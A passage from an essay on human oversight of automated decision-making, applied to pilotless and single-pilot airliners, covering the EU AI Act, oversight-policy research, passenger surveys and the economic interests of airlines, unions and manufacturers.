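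It can be hard to say which decision a machine has made. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems* describes an English local authority that used a program to predict which older people were at risk of falling. Staff phoned the people it listed and decided what help to offer, so the project team often reminded one another that the program did not decide anybody's care. But anyone the program missed got no call, and staff could not find them by checking the list. Similarly, a flight computer that offers a captain three diversion airports has decided which airports to leave out.

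The EU's AI Act has more detailed requirements. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 14 will require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

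These requirements apply to aviation only indirectly, and they don't clearly forbid flying without pilots, since a person on the ground might count as the overseer. But EASA would struggle to reconcile them with a machine that nobody could overrule in time. In flight, the closest equivalent of a stop button would be a command to land at the nearest suitable airport.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions. Canada goes further and requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk systems. Green concludes that most research shows people can't reliably do what these policies require, which fits the evidence that overrides often make decisions less accurate. He also thinks the policies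 do harm because they make faulty algorithms seem safe to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to junior staff, who would be what Elish calls moral crumple zones.

Green would require an agency to give a written justification for using an algorithm at all, and evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The agency could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification through a democratic process. Green is writing about government decisions such as those on bail and welfare, where the goals are less clear than in a landing. But his demand for evidence applies equally well to pilots, because a law that requires a pilot on board doesn't ensure that the pilot can help in an emergency.

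Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, call a similar mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. The three law professors disagree about how far to trust algorithms, but agree that regulators should decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole system. A person might be there to correct errors, to keep things going when the machine fails, to take responsibility, or to treat people with dignity. On an airliner, a person needs current flying skills and enough time to act if the job is to correct errors, but not if it is to look after passengers.

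### Passengers who did not choose the machine

Most surveys find that passengers don't want to fly without pilots, or with only one. Nusca (2017) and Digital Trends describe a large international survey that the investment bank UBS ran in 2017. The American pilots' union that Ambrosi leads commissioned another, Ipsos' *Few Would be Comfortable with Flying on Pilotless Airliners* (2018). The Australian and International Pilots Association (AIPA) commissioned a third, covered in its *Passengers reject single-pilot flights*. Petersen (2023) reported AIPA's results that November in *Would You Fly On A Plane With Only One Pilot?*. Stewart and Harris (2019) surveyed people in Britain for *Passenger Attitudes to Flying on a Single-Pilot Commercial Aircraft*.

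| Survey | Sample | Pilots on board | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, 2017 | 8,000 people in several countries | None | 17% willing to fly, 54% would probably refuse |
| Ipsos, July 2018 | 1,109 American adults | None | 15% comfortable, 81% not |
| Stewart and Harris, 2019 | 117 people in Britain | One, on a short flight | 46% willing, 6% unsure, 49% unwilling |
| AIPA, reported November 2023 | 1,022 Australian adults | One | 89% would feel less safe |

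The British sample was small, and Stewart and Harris did not choose it to represent the population. They think people are becoming more accepting, because one survey published in 2003 found 10.5 per cent willing to fly without a pilot and another in 2015 found 34.8 per cent. But the figures from 2017 and 2018 are lower than the 2015 figure, and the surveys asked different questions, so the trend is unclear.

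Respondents were not asked about a machine that had proved safer than a crew, so their answers are also weak evidence of what people would do if the five premises held. People in Stewart and Harris's discussion groups considered single-pilot flights dangerous until proven safe, and wanted to see test results. Much of the public's reluctance may therefore be reasonable doubt about the evidence, which better evidence could change.

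Passengers today don't choose their pilots or decide whether the autopilot will land the aircraft. They rely on a regulator to set the standard. An airline without pilots could still tell people before they book, and those who objected could pay more to fly with a crew where an airline offered the choice. People under the flight path would have no such choice, but their governments could refuse to allow the flight, because the Chicago Convention of 1944 requires an aircraft without a pilot to have special permission from each country it flies over.

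Woods argues that this kind of distrust kills people. He says people often prefer a human who performs worse to a machine that performs better because they ask whether the machine is risky but forget to compare it with the alternative. If crews have four fatal accidents a year and the machine would have two, each year of delay means the loss of two more aircraft and most of the people on them. Woods would make machines the default for jobs such as surgery, judging and driving taxis, and require people to justify using a human instead. He would also consider banning humans from making some decisions.

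Woods has weaker evidence on removing people than on distrust. He cites Tesla's 2018 claim that its cars had one accident or near-accident every 3.34 million miles with driver assistance on, compared with one crash every 492,000 miles for all American cars. But Tesla published those figures itself, human drivers were supervising the cars, and Woods acknowledges that a fairer comparison would use new cars of similar value. He also says the pilots' ability to override the automation contributed to the loss of Air France 447, but the autopilot had disconnected by itself, so the crew had no working autopilot to override.

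Woods separates choices that affect mainly the person making them from choices that endanger others. A patient may prefer a less accurate human doctor, but a bad driver puts everyone on the road at risk. A passenger who pays extra for a crew is closer to the patient, although a crash could also kill people on the ground. So Woods's argument gives some support to letting passengers choose.

He goes further and says that it can make sense to adopt a machine that performs worse than people if it will soon become much better. This would expose today's passengers to extra danger for the benefit of later ones. The objection about consent is strongest here, and in aviation the requirement for an equivalent level of safety rules out adopting such a machine.

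Imposing even a safer machine on unwilling passengers could increase deaths, because some would drive instead. Suppose a million people make a 500-mile trip. If one crewed flight in five million crashes and kills everyone on board, an average of 0.2 of them would die flying with a crew, and 0.1 would die flying with a machine that was twice as safe. If they all drove alone, about 5.5 would die, at the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The extra road deaths would therefore cancel out the machine's advantage if only about 2 per cent of passengers switched to driving. This supports Woods's view that distrust is dangerous, but it also means airlines would have to win people's trust before removing the pilots.

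### Who gains and who loses

Much of the debate comes from people with money or jobs at stake. Nusca reports that UBS estimated pilotless flight could save airlines up to $35 billion a year: $31 billion from employing fewer highly skilled staff, $3 billion from training and $1 billion from fuel. According to Fox Business' *Airlines and passengers to benefit from pilotless planes, says new study*, American fares could fall by 11 per cent, but only if the technology added no costs and airlines passed on all the savings. UBS thought the change could begin in 2025, but airliners still carry two pilots.

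Stewart and Harris cite an estimate that removing only one pilot would save up to $60 billion a year. That is nearly twice the estimate for removing both, so at least one of these estimates is probably far off.

Estimating the saving from pilots' share of costs gives a smaller figure. Crews account for up to 13 per cent of an airline's operating costs excluding fuel, and pilots for about 67 per cent of crew costs on an airliner with three cabin crew. Pilots therefore make up at most about 9 per cent of these operating costs, and removing one of the two would save a little over 4 per cent. On the average return fare of $351 in 2017, that is at most $15, before the airline pays for any new equipment.

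Researchers have asked people about much bigger discounts than that, including fares 20 and 50 per cent lower in Stewart and Harris's survey. In the Ipsos poll, 77 per cent of Americans said they would refuse to fly without pilots even if the ticket were 10 per cent cheaper, and 66 per cent would still refuse if it were 30 per cent cheaper. Cheaper tickets alone are therefore unlikely to persuade most passengers.

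Most of the airlines' savings would come from what they pay pilots. AIPA says that cutting the number of pilots would undoubtedly reduce safety, and warns that airlines that do so could lose customers. It also quotes the international pilots' federation, which accuses companies of an "aggressive" lobbying campaign. The unions may be right about safety, but they would have a reason to oppose the change even if they were wrong.

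Their interest also affects the polls. Ipsos told Americans about a bill to help airlines remove one pilot from cargo aircraft "as a first step to removing all pilots from all airlines", and 69 per cent opposed it. Congress was considering only a research programme on single-pilot cargo flights, so the question also asked people to judge a much larger change. Makers have an interest too, and Woods, though he wants people to trust machines more, warns that their financial incentives are a good reason to be wary of widespread adoption.

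Passengers have an interest in both safety and lower fares, but no organisation as prominent as the airlines or the unions speaks for them in this debate. Green's procedure could help if regulators adapted it to aviation. Before allowing flights with fewer pilots, a regulator would publish its reasons and evidence and let the public challenge both. Companies would then have to disclose their test results and the kind of detail that manufacturers did not give EASA's researchers, and the unions would have to respond to that evidence.
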